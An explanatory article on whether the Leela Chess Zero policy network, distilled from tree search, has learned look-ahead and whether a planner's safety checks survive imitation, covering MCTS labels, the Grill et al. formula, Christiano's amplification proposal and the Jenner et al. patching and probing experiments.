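# Learned look-ahead and planning in policy networks, and what becomes of the planner's safety checks

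## Background: planners, policy networks and look-ahead inside a network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that searches thousands of possible continuations before each move, guided by a neural network. Leela's developers train such networks to copy the choices a search produces, and a network trained this way can also play chess without search. It passes the position through its layers once and returns a move. Playing this way, it is weaker than the best humans but far stronger than most amateurs. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the activations of one of these networks (the numbers it computes between input and output) represent moves that neither side has played yet.

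So part of what a planner does seems to have reappeared inside the network. A planner looks for actions that lead to good outcomes and rejects actions that lead to bad ones or break a rule. A network that learns to copy the planner's choices might rebuild both functions, or only the search for good outcomes, without the checks.

### From search to policy network

The network inside Leela has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each available move. The *value head* predicts how the game will end, in Leela's case as separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. A *policy network* is any neural network that takes a state and gives a probability for each available action. A *raw policy* is a policy network used with no search run around it. Leela can play this way in its "policyhead" mode, which Leela Chess Zero's *Overview* describes. In this mode, the engine evaluates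 a single position and plays the move with the highest probability.

Normally the engine combines the network with *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), a planning procedure that tries out sequences of moves and concentrates on those that turn out well. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* outlines the procedure. The engine keeps a tree of positions with the current one at the root. It repeatedly walks down the tree, favouring moves with a good average result so far and moves that the policy head rates highly but the search has seldom visited. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the value head estimates the outcome, or the engine uses the actual result if the game is over. The engine then uses that value to update the average of every move on the path back to the root. After many such walks, it plays the move it has visited most. A move that looks strong but allows a crushing reply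 will attract many visits at first, then fewer as the search finds the reply and the move's average falls.

Leela follows the algorithm of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which examined about 80,000 positions a second in chess (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). A raw policy examines only the current position before choosing a move.

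*Distillation* links the two. It means training a network to reproduce the choices of a slower or larger system, the *teacher*, which here is the search. For each training position, the search produces a distribution of visits, and training adjusts the network until its own probabilities come close to that distribution. AlphaZero did this in a loop, with each improved network guiding the next round of searches. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes the same arrangement as an expert and an apprentice. The expert, a slow tree search, supplies the moves. The apprentice, a fast network, learns to imitate them and then makes the expert stronger. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied was trained without this loop, on the search results of an earlier Leela model.

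Newer Leela networks have the same kind of teacher. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a design that learns from the engine's self-play searches and has since helped Leela beat Stockfish, the perennial computer chess champion, in major tournaments. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) state that the released network distils the visit counts of a tree search. They also caution against the label "grandmaster" for networks that play without search. The caution is justified, since one such network rated 2895 against humans in online blitz but 2299 in a tournament of engines.

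### Look-ahead, plan and search

People use these three words loosely, and much of the disagreement about what such networks do arises because people mean different ones. A puzzle from Jenner and colleagues helps to distinguish them. White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. If a *move* is one turn by one player, the knight move is the 1st, the pawn capture the 2nd and the rook move the 3rd. The whole sequence is the *principal variation*, the best line of play for both sides.

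*Look-ahead* means computing future moves and using them to choose the present one. In a network with look-ahead, the activations would represent the rook arriving on h4, and that representation would help raise the knight move's probability. A network could also find the knight move without look-ahead. If similar arrangements of pieces came up often in training, the arrangement alone might be enough to raise the move's probability.

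*Search* is more demanding. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines it as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. In the puzzle, a network that searches would also work out where another first move leads, compare the two lines and choose the knight line. A network that only looks ahead might go straight from the mate on h4 to the move that prepares it, without computing a second line. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview with Filan, Jenner described both possibilities and said that the published experiments do not distinguish them. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) has since reported evidence that Leela considers several sequences of moves, so it would be wrong to assume that it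 only ever follows one.

A *plan* is a sequence of future actions that a network represents and that guides what it does. Taufeeque and colleagues require two conditions for a network to have a plan. A simple model must be able to predict the future actions from the network's internal state, and changing that state must change the actions to match. A network can meet both conditions without search, by repeatedly revising a single plan.

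The distinction matters for the safety checks because rejecting a bad action for its consequences seems to require that the network first represent the action as a candidate and work out what follows from it. A network that computes only the one good sequence of actions has no obvious place to do this. This argument rests on the definitions, though, and a network might avoid bad actions by some cruder route.

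### Safety checks and the pursuit of value

Suppose a dispatcher plans routes for a delivery van 3.2 metres high. The dispatcher estimates how long each road will take and prefers the quickest. The steps that find and prefer actions with high predicted value are the *value-seeking part* of the planning. The dispatcher also rules out every road that passes under a bridge lower than the van, even one that would save twenty minutes. This is a *safety check*, a step that rejects an action because of its predicted consequences or a rule, however valuable the action looks. Adding ten minutes to the estimate for each low bridge would not be a safety check, because the dispatcher could still choose a road with a low bridge if it was fast enough.

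Suppose a trainee learns the job from the dispatcher's log, which records only the chosen routes. If low bridges are rare on quick roads, the trainee can match almost every entry by learning to find quick roads. The bridges appear in the log only as occasional odd detours. One trainee might work out the reason for these detours, another might memorise them, and a third might dismiss them as noise, but all three would choose the same routes on an ordinary day.

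Chess has no clean equivalent of the low bridge. Its only absolute prohibition is on illegal moves, and the network that Jenner and colleagues studied doesn't have to learn it, because a fixed step after the learned layers sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. MCTS handles everything else through value. It rejects a blunder that loses the queen because the move's average result falls, not because a separate rule excludes it. Chess experiments can therefore test whether a network has rebuilt the refutation of bad moves, but they provide much less evidence about a constraint that is supposed to override value.

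### Networks with a teacher and networks without one

Leela's networks are distilled from a planner, so they are the natural place to look for what a network retains of one. Much of the other evidence comes from agents that never had a planner to copy. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one such agent on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The agent learned from reward alone: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for each box placed on a target, minus 1 for taking a box off, and a small penalty for every step. Researchers call such an agent *model-free* because it is given neither a model of how the game responds to its actions nor a planning procedure. The network is a *DRC* (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network that updates its internal state several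 times before each action.

A distilled network learns by imitating a teacher, and the teacher's checks could be lost in the process. The Sokoban agents have no teacher, so they are evidence of what training can produce without one. If a Sokoban agent avoids ruinous pushes because it has computed where they lead, then training on reward alone can produce a form of rejection. That would not show that a network trained by imitation keeps its teacher's ability to reject bad moves.

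### Reading and editing activations

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a specific piece of information from a network's activations. To look for the rook move in the puzzle above, a researcher would collect the network's activations on thousands of positions and label each with the square where the third move lands. They would then train the probe to predict the label and test it on positions held back from training. If the probe does well, the activations contain the information in a form the probe can decode.

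A probe's good score doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a score can mislead. The probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the label, such as an open file pointing at h4. A flexible probe may also be computing the answer itself. Researchers can test for that by training the same probe on random labels, or on a copy of the network with random weights, and seeing how much worse it does. But the information may also be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer, which even careful probing can't reveal. A poor score is ambiguous too, since the probe may be too weak. Jenner told Filan that the probing result by itself would have been suggestive but hard to interpret.

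The gap is a particular problem for safety checks. A probe might decode from a Sokoban agent's activations that a certain push would trap a box, but the agent might still push, or might hold back for an unrelated reason. Barez and colleagues list evaluating safety from probing results as an inappropriate use of probing.

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In *activation patching* they replace part of a network's activations with those from another input, to see how far the output depends on that part. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which carries over to chess as follows:

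1. Take a "clean" position, such as the puzzle, and a "corrupted" one that differs in a single detail, say an extra pawn that spoils the mate.
2. Run the network on the corrupted position and save its activations.
3. Run it on the clean position, but at one layer overwrite the activations for one square, such as h4, with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run as normal and compare the output with that of an undisturbed run.

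If the knight move's probability collapses, the activations on h4 carried something that the network needed in order to find it.

The chess experiments measure the drop in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. At 50%, the odds are 1 to 1 and the log odds are 0. A drop of 1.88 divides the odds by about 6.6, which lowers the probability from 50% to 13%. The same drop would lower a probability of 90% to 58%, so the change in probability depends on the starting point.

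Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, tests whether the activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while corrupting them in a clean run tests whether they are necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the output depends on two components together, restoring one of them has no effect, although damaging either breaks the behaviour. Damaging one component also changes nothing when the other is enough alone. Real networks contain such backups, which in one documented case compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so a small effect from damaging a component is weak evidence that it plays no part in the behaviour.

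A large effect is also easy to overinterpret. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a successful patch identifies one way of shifting the output, but doesn't establish that the mechanism is the only one or that it is indispensable. It recommends testing in both directions as a practical step towards establishing this. Even then, the result holds only for the kind of positions tested and for whatever differed between the clean and corrupted versions.

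*Ablation* is simpler. Researchers set a component or connection to zero and see what the network does without it. The change can be very narrow, such as cutting only the link that carries information from h4 to g6. Ablating a whole component is less precise. Zeroing everything stored on h4 would delete any trace of the future rook move, but also the fact that the square is empty. Zero may also be a value that the component never takes in normal play, in which case the network could fail just because its later layers receive meaningless input. Some researchers therefore substitute the component's average activation, and a careful study also ablates random components of the same size for comparison. Ablation would establish that a network has a safety check only if the damage were specific. The network would have to start choosing bad actions that it used to reject, while remaining as good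 as before at finding good ones.

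## What a search passes on to the network that imitates it

For each training position, a distilled network receives one number per legal move and the result of the game the position came from. It does not receive the search itself, so whatever led the search to reject a move can affect the network only through those numbers. The way the numbers are calculated therefore limits which of the planner's checks the network could learn.

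### From simulations to a label

Each walk down the tree in an AlphaZero-style search is a *simulation*. At every position on the way, the engine computes a score for each move and follows the move with the highest:

score(a) = Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have passed through move a, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P(a) is the *prior*, the probability that the policy head gives the move before any search. n(a) is the number of times the engine has visited the move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. C is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The second half of the formula is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks each time the engine visits the move.

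Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how Leela passes results back up the search tree. The value of a new position is the network's probability of a win minus its probability of a loss. The sign flips at each turn on the way back, because what is good for White is equally bad for Black. The search can refute a move because of this flip. At Black's turns, the same selection rule favours replies that have gone well for Black, so the search concentrates its visits on the most damaging reply, which lowers the average value of White's move.

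Traditional chess engines instead compute a *minimax* value, which assumes that each side always plays its best move, so a single refuting reply is enough to reject a move at once. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better, because errors in its evaluations tend to cancel out over many positions, while minimax carries the largest error straight to the root. With averaging, however, a refutation takes effect gradually, because the favourable visits from before the search found the reply still count towards the average.

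When the simulations are over, the engine divides each move's visits by the total:

π(a) = n(a) / N

The distribution π is the label for the policy head. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training and added random noise to the priors at the root so that the search would sometimes try moves the network underrated. Leela's self-play search instead stops once further visits barely change the distribution. On the chess puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues tested, this took a median of slightly more than 800 visits, and the label put on average more than 93% of its weight on the winning move.

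AlphaZero's training adjusts both heads to reduce a single loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term compares v, the value head's prediction, with z, the final result of the game (+1, 0 or −1). The middle term is the *cross-entropy* between the label π and the network's own probabilities p, which is smallest when the two match. The last term discourages large weights θ, with k setting its strength. In the policy head, the middle term raises or lowers each move's raw score in proportion to π(a) − p(a), the gap between the label and the network's current probability, so the label is the only information about the search that this update uses.

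The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied was trained outside AlphaZero's loop, by supervised learning on an earlier model's searches. They consider this objective similar to AlphaZero's, since both fit a network to the results of a search. But the searches that produced the training labels relied on the earlier model's priors and values. If that model consistently missed some kind of refutation, and the search didn't run long enough to correct for it, the labels contained the same errors.

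### What the label contains

The selection rule looks like an ad hoc recipe, and its inventors did design it by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the visit counts it produces approximate the solution of a well-defined problem. Among all probability distributions y over the moves, find the one that maximises

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ × KL(P, y)

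The sum is the average value of choosing moves according to y. KL(P, y) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ P(a) log (P(a) / y(a)), which measures how far y departs from the prior. This is a *regularised policy optimisation* problem, in which the objective rewards value and penalises moving away from the existing policy. The weight of the penalty is λ = C√N / (|A| + N), where N is the number of simulations and |A| is the number of available moves. This weight falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so a search a hundred times as long relies about a tenth as much on the prior.

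The exact solution is

y(a) = λ P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Grill and colleagues proved that the selection rule always picks the move for which one more visit would improve the objective fastest, so the visit distribution keeps moving towards the solution. If the solution stayed fixed during the search, the two would differ for any move by at most (|A| − 1) / (|A| + N). With 30 legal moves and 800 simulations, that is 3.5 percentage points.

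Grill and colleagues don't discuss safety, but their formula affects it. A move's share of the label depends on its prior and its average value, Q, relative to those of the other moves. A forced mate, a lost queen and a slightly worse pawn structure all enter the label in the same way, as a lower Q. The formula also gives every legal move with a prior above zero a share above zero. Since Q can't fall below −1, even a move that loses by force keeps a small share, so a search of this kind can reduce a move's share but can't forbid the move.

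Visit counts also lag behind values. Grill and colleagues point out that after a search discovers a promising continuation, many more simulations may pass before the counts reflect it. The same must be true when the search discovers a flaw in a move. If it finds the refuting reply only in its last few simulations, the move keeps the visits it has already collected, and the label still favors it. Grill and colleagues instead trained on the exact solution, which uses the final values. They tested this on a scaled-down MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that searches in a learned model of its environment. On the video game *Ms Pacman* with only 5 simulations per step, the new label accounted for most of the improvement over the original algorithm. With 50 simulations, it made no noticeable difference. Leela's searches use far more simulations per available move, so late discoveries probably distort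 few of its labels.

### Where the checks sit in the teacher

A fixed step removes illegal moves from the network's output, so the loss does not penalize the learned layers for rating an illegal move highly. Training therefore does not teach the network to avoid illegal moves, and without the fixed step, it might choose one.

Checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule do leave a trace, because the search gives them exact scores that feed into the averages and, through them, the visit counts. The network can learn from that trace only if its input contains what the rule depends on. For example, a draw by repetition depends on earlier positions, and AlphaZero's input includes the recent history of the board, a repetition count and a count of moves without progress. Without that information, two positions could have the same input but different labels, and no network could tell them apart.

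Of the search's checks, chess networks have the best chance of learning the refutation of blunders, because it shapes almost every label. But the label contains only the outcome of the refutation, not the refuting reply, the number of moves it took or the piece it won.

Planners built for safety may add hard constraints, which rule out an action however high its value. A designer can remove forbidden actions before planning starts, build the constraint into the planning problem (as in model predictive control, or MPC), or use a separate component called a shield to block a forbidden action after the planner chooses it. Whether the constraint affects what the network learns depends on where the constraint acts and which quantity the network learns to imitate.

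### Three moves and 800 visits

Suppose White has three moves. The queen can capture a pawn on b7, the king can castle, or a pawn can advance. The policy head gives the capture a prior of 50%, castling 40% and the pawn advance 10%, and the exploration constant C is 1.5.

The capture looks good at first. Its first 18 visits return an average of +0.5. Then the search finds a rook move that traps the queen, and the next 22 visits return −0.6, which brings the average down to about −0.1. Castling averages 0.40 and the pawn advance 0.32. After 800 visits the counts are 40 for the capture, 720 for castling and 40 for the pawn advance. The scores in the selection rule have levelled out at about 0.42:

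- capture: −0.10 + 0.52
- castling: 0.40 + 0.02
- pawn advance: 0.32 + 0.10

The label is therefore 5%, 90% and 5%. The capture and the pawn advance both get 5%, so the policy head can't learn from this label that the capture loses the queen while the pawn advance is a reasonable move with a low prior.

Now remove the rook, so that the capture is simply a good move worth 0.5, and add an artificial rule that White's queen must never enter Black's half of the board. A designer could enforce this rule in several ways, and the selection rule gives the approximate visit counts for each, if the other priors and values stay as they were:

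| How the teacher rejects the capture | Visits (capture, castling, pawn advance) | Label for the capture |
|---|---|---|
| A reply refutes it during the search | 40, 720, 40 | 5% |
| The search scores breaking the rule as a lost game | 14, 746, 40 | 2% |
| The planner removes the capture before searching | 0, 760, 40 | 0% |
| A filter blocks the capture after the search | 654, 127, 19 | 82% |

In the first three cases the labels are nearly the same. Suppose a network has learned to output 5%, 90% and 5% in positions like this one. When the planner removes the capture, the network's loss is only about 0.05 higher than a perfect imitator's. If it swapped the capture and castling, giving the capture 90%, its loss would be about 2.8 higher. Training therefore strongly pushes the network to prefer castling, but barely pushes it to distinguish a refuted move from a forbidden one. If the opponent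 could reply with immediate checkmate, the capture's value would fall towards −1, and even the small difference between the top two rows would almost vanish.

Sandmann and colleagues report that Leela's training search in practice evaluates every legal move at the root at least once, so only a move that the planner had removed would get exactly zero, the value in the third row. But zero visits is only slightly different from one visit in 800, and the zero doesn't identify the rule that removed the move.

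The problem is more serious with a filter, because the search runs as if the rule did not exist and the forbidden capture gets the most visits. A network trained on those visit counts learns to prefer the capture. If the designer trained the network on the moves actually played, the label would be castling instead, so the choice of training target can determine whether a constraint reaches the network at all.

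The value head's training also differs. AlphaZero chose its moves in training games in proportion to their visits, so it would play a refuted capture about once in 20 such positions, and the value head would learn from games in which White had lost the queen. If the planner removes the capture before searching, no game continues from it, so the value head never learns from the results of breaking the rule.

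A network might still learn the reason from many labels together, even though no single label contains it. In other positions the queen has an escape square and the capture becomes the favourite, but the artificial rule would still exclude it. A network that computes what happens to the queen would fit this whole set of labels better than one that has learned to avoid the capture in general. How much better depends on how often the training games contain such contrasts. If they are rare, a network that generally avoids the capture would fit almost as well.

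### Christiano and the imitation step

The worry that imitation could make a safe system unsafe comes from writing about *iterated amplification*, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano's October 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* used AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, as a working model of the proposal. AlphaGo Zero's policy learns to bypass the search, in the same kind of loop as AlphaZero's.

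Christiano suggested replacing the tree search with another slow process. For instance, a model could call on itself many times to think longer about a question, then be trained to give the same answer directly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei developed this idea into a training method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). The method combines solutions to easier subproblems into a training signal for harder ones. They describe it as a close relative of expert iteration that needs no external reward function.

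Such a loop moves towards a fixed point, a policy that the slow process no longer changes. The result can be safe only if the slow process keeps the system *aligned*, with aims that match what people want. Christiano judged that tree search towards a simple goal in the real world would fail this condition. Grill and colleagues' formula is consistent with that judgement, because at a fixed point every move that still has any probability must have the same search value. The policy therefore ends up with only the standards contained in the value estimate.

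That objection concerns the teacher, but a reader called Ofer raised a problem with the imitator in a comment on Christiano's post. Ofer argued that an arbitrary supervised update of the policy and value function is not safe, and that making this step safe seemed the hardest challenge of the approach. The discussion turned to adversarial training, verification and transparency as possible solutions. Ofer accepted that these might help but doubted that the resulting systems could compete with ones trained without such restrictions.

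Alex Mennen's *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (2018) identifies a limit of the comparison with Go. People often don't separate a Go program's alignment from its capability, and they measure its success on a single axis. Chess labels have the same limitation because they rank moves on one scale. An imitator that loses some of its teacher's ability to reject bad moves will play weaker chess, but its rating won't show whether it has become worse at finding good moves or at rejecting bad ones.

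### Telling a learned check from a low learned value

The three tests below are inferences from the worked example and do not come from the literature. Each changes a situation so that a safety check and a low learned value should lead to different behaviour.

A safety check should keep rejecting an unsafe move however much the move appears to gain. In the worked example, raising the capture's average from −0.1 to 0.5 raises its share of the label from 5% to 82%. A network that has only learned a low value for the capture should shift in the same direction, whereas one that has learned the rule should keep rejecting it. A researcher could build a series of positions in which the capture wins a pawn, a knight and then a rook, and track the probability the network gives it. When the rule being tested is about refutations, the capture must stay bad after Black's best reply, for example because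 that reply is checkmate. Otherwise the network would be right to play it. A very large learned penalty would look like a rule until the capture won enough to outweigh it, so some of the captures should win more than any in the training data.

A check should also respond to changed consequences, not only to surface features. The researcher could give White's queen an escape square on the far side of the board without changing anything around b7. The trap would no longer work, and the probability of the capture should rise sharply. In another pair of positions, moving one distant Black rook could turn a safe capture into a losing one. A network that has learned only that queens usually get into trouble on b7 would treat both positions in each pair alike. To test a constraint, the researcher has to change something that affects the rule's condition. If the delivery company replaces its 3.2-metre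 van with one of 2.5 metres, a trainee who understands the detours, unlike one who has memorised them, will start using some of the low bridges. An accurate value estimate would also pass this test, so a pass is evidence that the network computes consequences, but not that it would obey a rule that conflicts with its own value estimate.

Finally, a check should hold in states unlike the training data. Imitation determines a network's behaviour only in labelled states, so networks that agree on every label can behave differently elsewhere. Because a network tends to get worse at everything in unfamiliar positions, a researcher would need to measure two rates in the same positions: how often it finds a strong move when one exists, and how often it avoids a tempting move that a reply refutes. If both rates fall together, the network has become worse in general. If it still finds the strong moves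 but starts to play the tempting ones, its ability to find good moves has carried over to the new positions but its ability to reject bad ones has not. The second failure is worse for safety, because the network would remain competent without the check.

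## Look-ahead inside the Leela chess network

For the knight puzzle, a label produced by search would put nearly all its weight on the knight's move to g6 and contain nothing about the rook's later move to h4. Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's network nevertheless represents the rook move and uses it to choose the knight move. Earlier studies had found reasoning algorithms in networks that researchers trained on simple tasks in order to study them, whereas Leela's network was already part of a strong chess engine.

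In the puzzle, Black's king is on h8, behind a pawn on h7. When that pawn captures the knight on g6, it leaves the h-file, so White's rook can move from d4 to h4 and give checkmate.

### How the network scores a move

The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is a *transformer*, the kind of network behind modern language models. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Leela's network does the same with the 64 squares of the board. It keeps 768 numbers for each square, and every layer updates them. Researchers can therefore examine or replace what the network stores on h4 after layer 10, for example. (Layer numbers run from 0 to 14.)

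Information moves between squares through *attention*. Each layer has 24 attention *heads*, and each head computes a 64-by-64 table of weights. For example, the entry for g6 and h4 determines how much information the head copies from h4 to g6. The 360 heads have about 1.5 million such entries. The designers also built some of the geometry of chess into the input by marking, for each square, the squares that some type of piece could reach from it in one move.

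At the end, the policy head gives every move a raw score:

score(s → t) = a(h_s) · b(h_t)

Here s is the *source square*, which the piece leaves, and t is the *target square*, where it lands. The final activations on those squares are h_s and h_t, and a and b are small learned functions. The dot multiplies together, number by number, the lists that a and b produce, and adds the products. A last step turns the scores of the legal moves into probabilities.

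The knight move's score therefore depends only on the final activations on g6 and on the knight's starting square. If the rook's future arrival on h4 affects that score, the attention layers must bring the information to one of those two squares. Since the formula requires the network to store the present move on its source and target squares, Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would store future moves on their own source and target squares.

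The original network takes the last eight positions of the game as input, but a position altered for an experiment has no real history. Jenner and colleagues therefore made one change to the network, training it further until it played equally well from the current position alone. Cruz later used this version too. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments with the game history included and found similar patterns, so the extra training is unlikely to have created the effects.

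### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Human players also judge many positions on general principles, without calculating. To find positions where general principles would probably fail, they started with about 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website. Each puzzle has a single winning first move and comes with its principal variation. They used only puzzles with a variation of at least three moves, and they compared Leela with a much weaker relative, a network of just 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

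- The weak network gave each of the player's own moves in the principal variation a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The first condition removes puzzles that simple pattern matching can solve. The second ensures there is a known line to look for, since a network that fails a puzzle could be following any wrong line. The third keeps the opponent's reply obvious. If Black had two good replies, White's next move would depend on Black's choice, and there would be no single third move to find in the activations.

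About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. Sandmann and colleagues rebuilt the filtered set and got 23,601 puzzles. They say they used the same criteria but give the cut-offs for the weak network as 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply, so the exact thresholds are slightly uncertain.

Because of this filtering, every average that follows describes positions selected to make look-ahead visible. This is a legitimate way to study a mechanism, and according to the paper, the team chose the thresholds by looking at puzzles and didn't tune them on the results of the experiments. In the team's post announcing the work, Jenner adds that early results on ordinary tactics puzzles were noisy and often small, and became cleaner as soon as the team discarded the puzzles that the weak network could solve.

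### One changed square

Activation patching needs a second, corrupted version of each position. If the two versions differ too much, most of the network's activations will also differ, and patching won't isolate the ones that matter. Jenner and colleagues therefore wanted a small change that makes the winning move fail for a reason that is easy to miss.

The researchers generated candidate positions automatically by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square, which gives a few hundred legal candidates for a typical position. They kept those that pushed Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but lowered the weak network's log odds for it by no more than 0.2. They also discarded changes that made the position clearly better for the player, because these often work by making another move even more attractive, such as capturing a free queen. Of the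 rest, they chose the one that changed the weak network's output least.

In the knight puzzle, the changed square is h6, between h4 and Black's king. A piece on h6 blocks the rook's check from h4, so the knight sacrifice just loses a knight. The squares next to the knight's landing square look much as before, and the weak network barely reacts. Leela's output does change, so it must depend on something the weak network doesn't compute.

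### The square where the rook will land

In the first experiment, Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell.

In the knight puzzle, the most sensitive square changes with depth. It is h6 in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 in late layers. The importance of h6 and g6 was predictable, because the two inputs differ at h6 and the policy head reads the knight move's score partly from g6. The importance of h4 was not predictable, because h4 is empty in both versions of the puzzle and the first move doesn't involve it.

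The same pattern appears across the whole set. Patching the target square of the 3rd move in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the changed square and the targets of the 1st and 3rd moves. These largest effects average 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% only to 37%. The comparison is demanding because it uses the most sensitive of the 61 squares in each puzzle.

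This makes it unlikely that Leela finds the winning move only from features around the square where the piece lands, or that the 3rd move's target is just one of many squares that matter in a tactical position. But the experiment doesn't show what the network stores on h4, which could be the rook move itself or a cruder signal that the h-file is open. Jenner told Filan that the team could think of no explanation for such large differences other than future moves, but that ruling out every alternative is harder for these experiments than for the probe.

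Two features of the result remain unexplained. The squares of the opponent's reply matter much less, and the network seems to store moves mainly on their target squares, although the policy head also uses source squares.

### From h4 back to g6

If h4 matters in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones, something must carry information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn, and one head, L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12), had a much larger average effect than the rest.

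In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 entries is the one that moves information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square. In the knight puzzle, this is the link from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time" because it takes information about a later move to the square of an earlier one, although this all happens within a single pass through the network.

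To test the link, they set only that entry to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. This control rules out the possibility that any damage to L12H12 would cause such a large drop. The drop depends on cutting the particular connection that look-ahead would need.

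L12H12 leaves much of the network's behavior unexplained. In most puzzles, cutting the link has an effect of less than 1.5, so the network either uses other routes or depends less on the third move. Jenner and colleagues think other heads may play a similar role.

### What a rook on h4 would do

Moving a rook to h4 is worthwhile only because of what the rook does there. A planner would work this out by placing the rook on h4 and examining the new position. Jenner and colleagues looked for a counterpart to this step in attention heads that follow the way a piece moves. A "rook head", for instance, mostly connects squares on the same row or column. They inspected attention tables in random positions and found 22 such *piece-movement heads* for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly through the layers. They found at most a handful for queens, and suspect that the network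 combines rook and bishop heads instead.

The experiment blocks information from leaving the 3rd move's target square through the heads for the piece that will land there. In the knight puzzle, this would mean cutting every connection out of h4 in all 29 rook heads, except the one to d4, where the rook starts. With that connection intact, the network can still represent the rook's move to h4 and loses only the information about what the rook would attack from there.

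The knight puzzle only illustrates this test, because its line ends with the rook move. Jenner and colleagues restricted the test to longer lines, in which the third move has further consequences to work out. In 60% of those puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other piece types or information from a random square had little effect.

The 60% isn't directly comparable with the 10% for L12H12, because for a rook this intervention removes 63 entries in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in total, while the L12H12 intervention removes only one. The controls are more informative. Cutting the same connections at a random square does less damage, so the number of connections removed doesn't explain the effect. Cutting them at h4 in the bishop or knight heads also does less damage than in the rook heads, which wouldn't happen if the network needed h4 only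 as a generally busy square. This suggests that the network processes h4 partly as if a rook already stood there.

A simpler explanation is possible. Rook heads presumably also register which lines are open and which pieces defend each other, and blocking them at h4 would disrupt that too. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that these heads probably have many functions unrelated to look-ahead.

### Reading the third move from the activations

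The third experiment asks whether a simple formula can pick out the third move from the activations. The formula imitates the calculation by which L12H12 decides how strongly to connect two squares. Let t₁ be the target square of the 1st move, t₃ that of the 3rd, and h_y the activations on square y after a given layer. The probability the probe gives to square y is

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c )

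U and V are learned tables of weights that each compress the 768 numbers of a square into 32, and c is a learned constant. The dot product measures how well the compressed version of square y matches that of the first move's target. The *softmax* turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the knight puzzle, the probe starts from g6 and should pick out h4. The probe is *bilinear* because its score is linear in the activations of each of the two squares.

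A second probe of the same form, with its own weights, takes h4 and looks for the square the rook comes from:

Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax_y( (U′ h_y) · (V′ h_t₃) + c′ )

Jenner and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rises with depth and peaks at 92% after layer 12. The 92% is for predicting the square where the piece lands, although the abstract describes it as predicting the move. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the analysis, they reached 90% on puzzles that Leela solves.

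The same probe reaches 15% accuracy when trained on a copy of the network with random weights. Random guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the probe can evidently learn something about the third move from the position itself, which even a random network passes along. But most of the 92% accuracy depends on what training added to Leela's activations.

Patching showed only that h4 matters, while the probe shows that the activations identify h4 as the square where the next piece will land. It is unclear whether later layers use the information in this form. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often spoils Leela's play, but that random changes do similar damage. It would be more convincing if adding a direction to the activations made the network prepare for a different third move, but Jenner had no such result.

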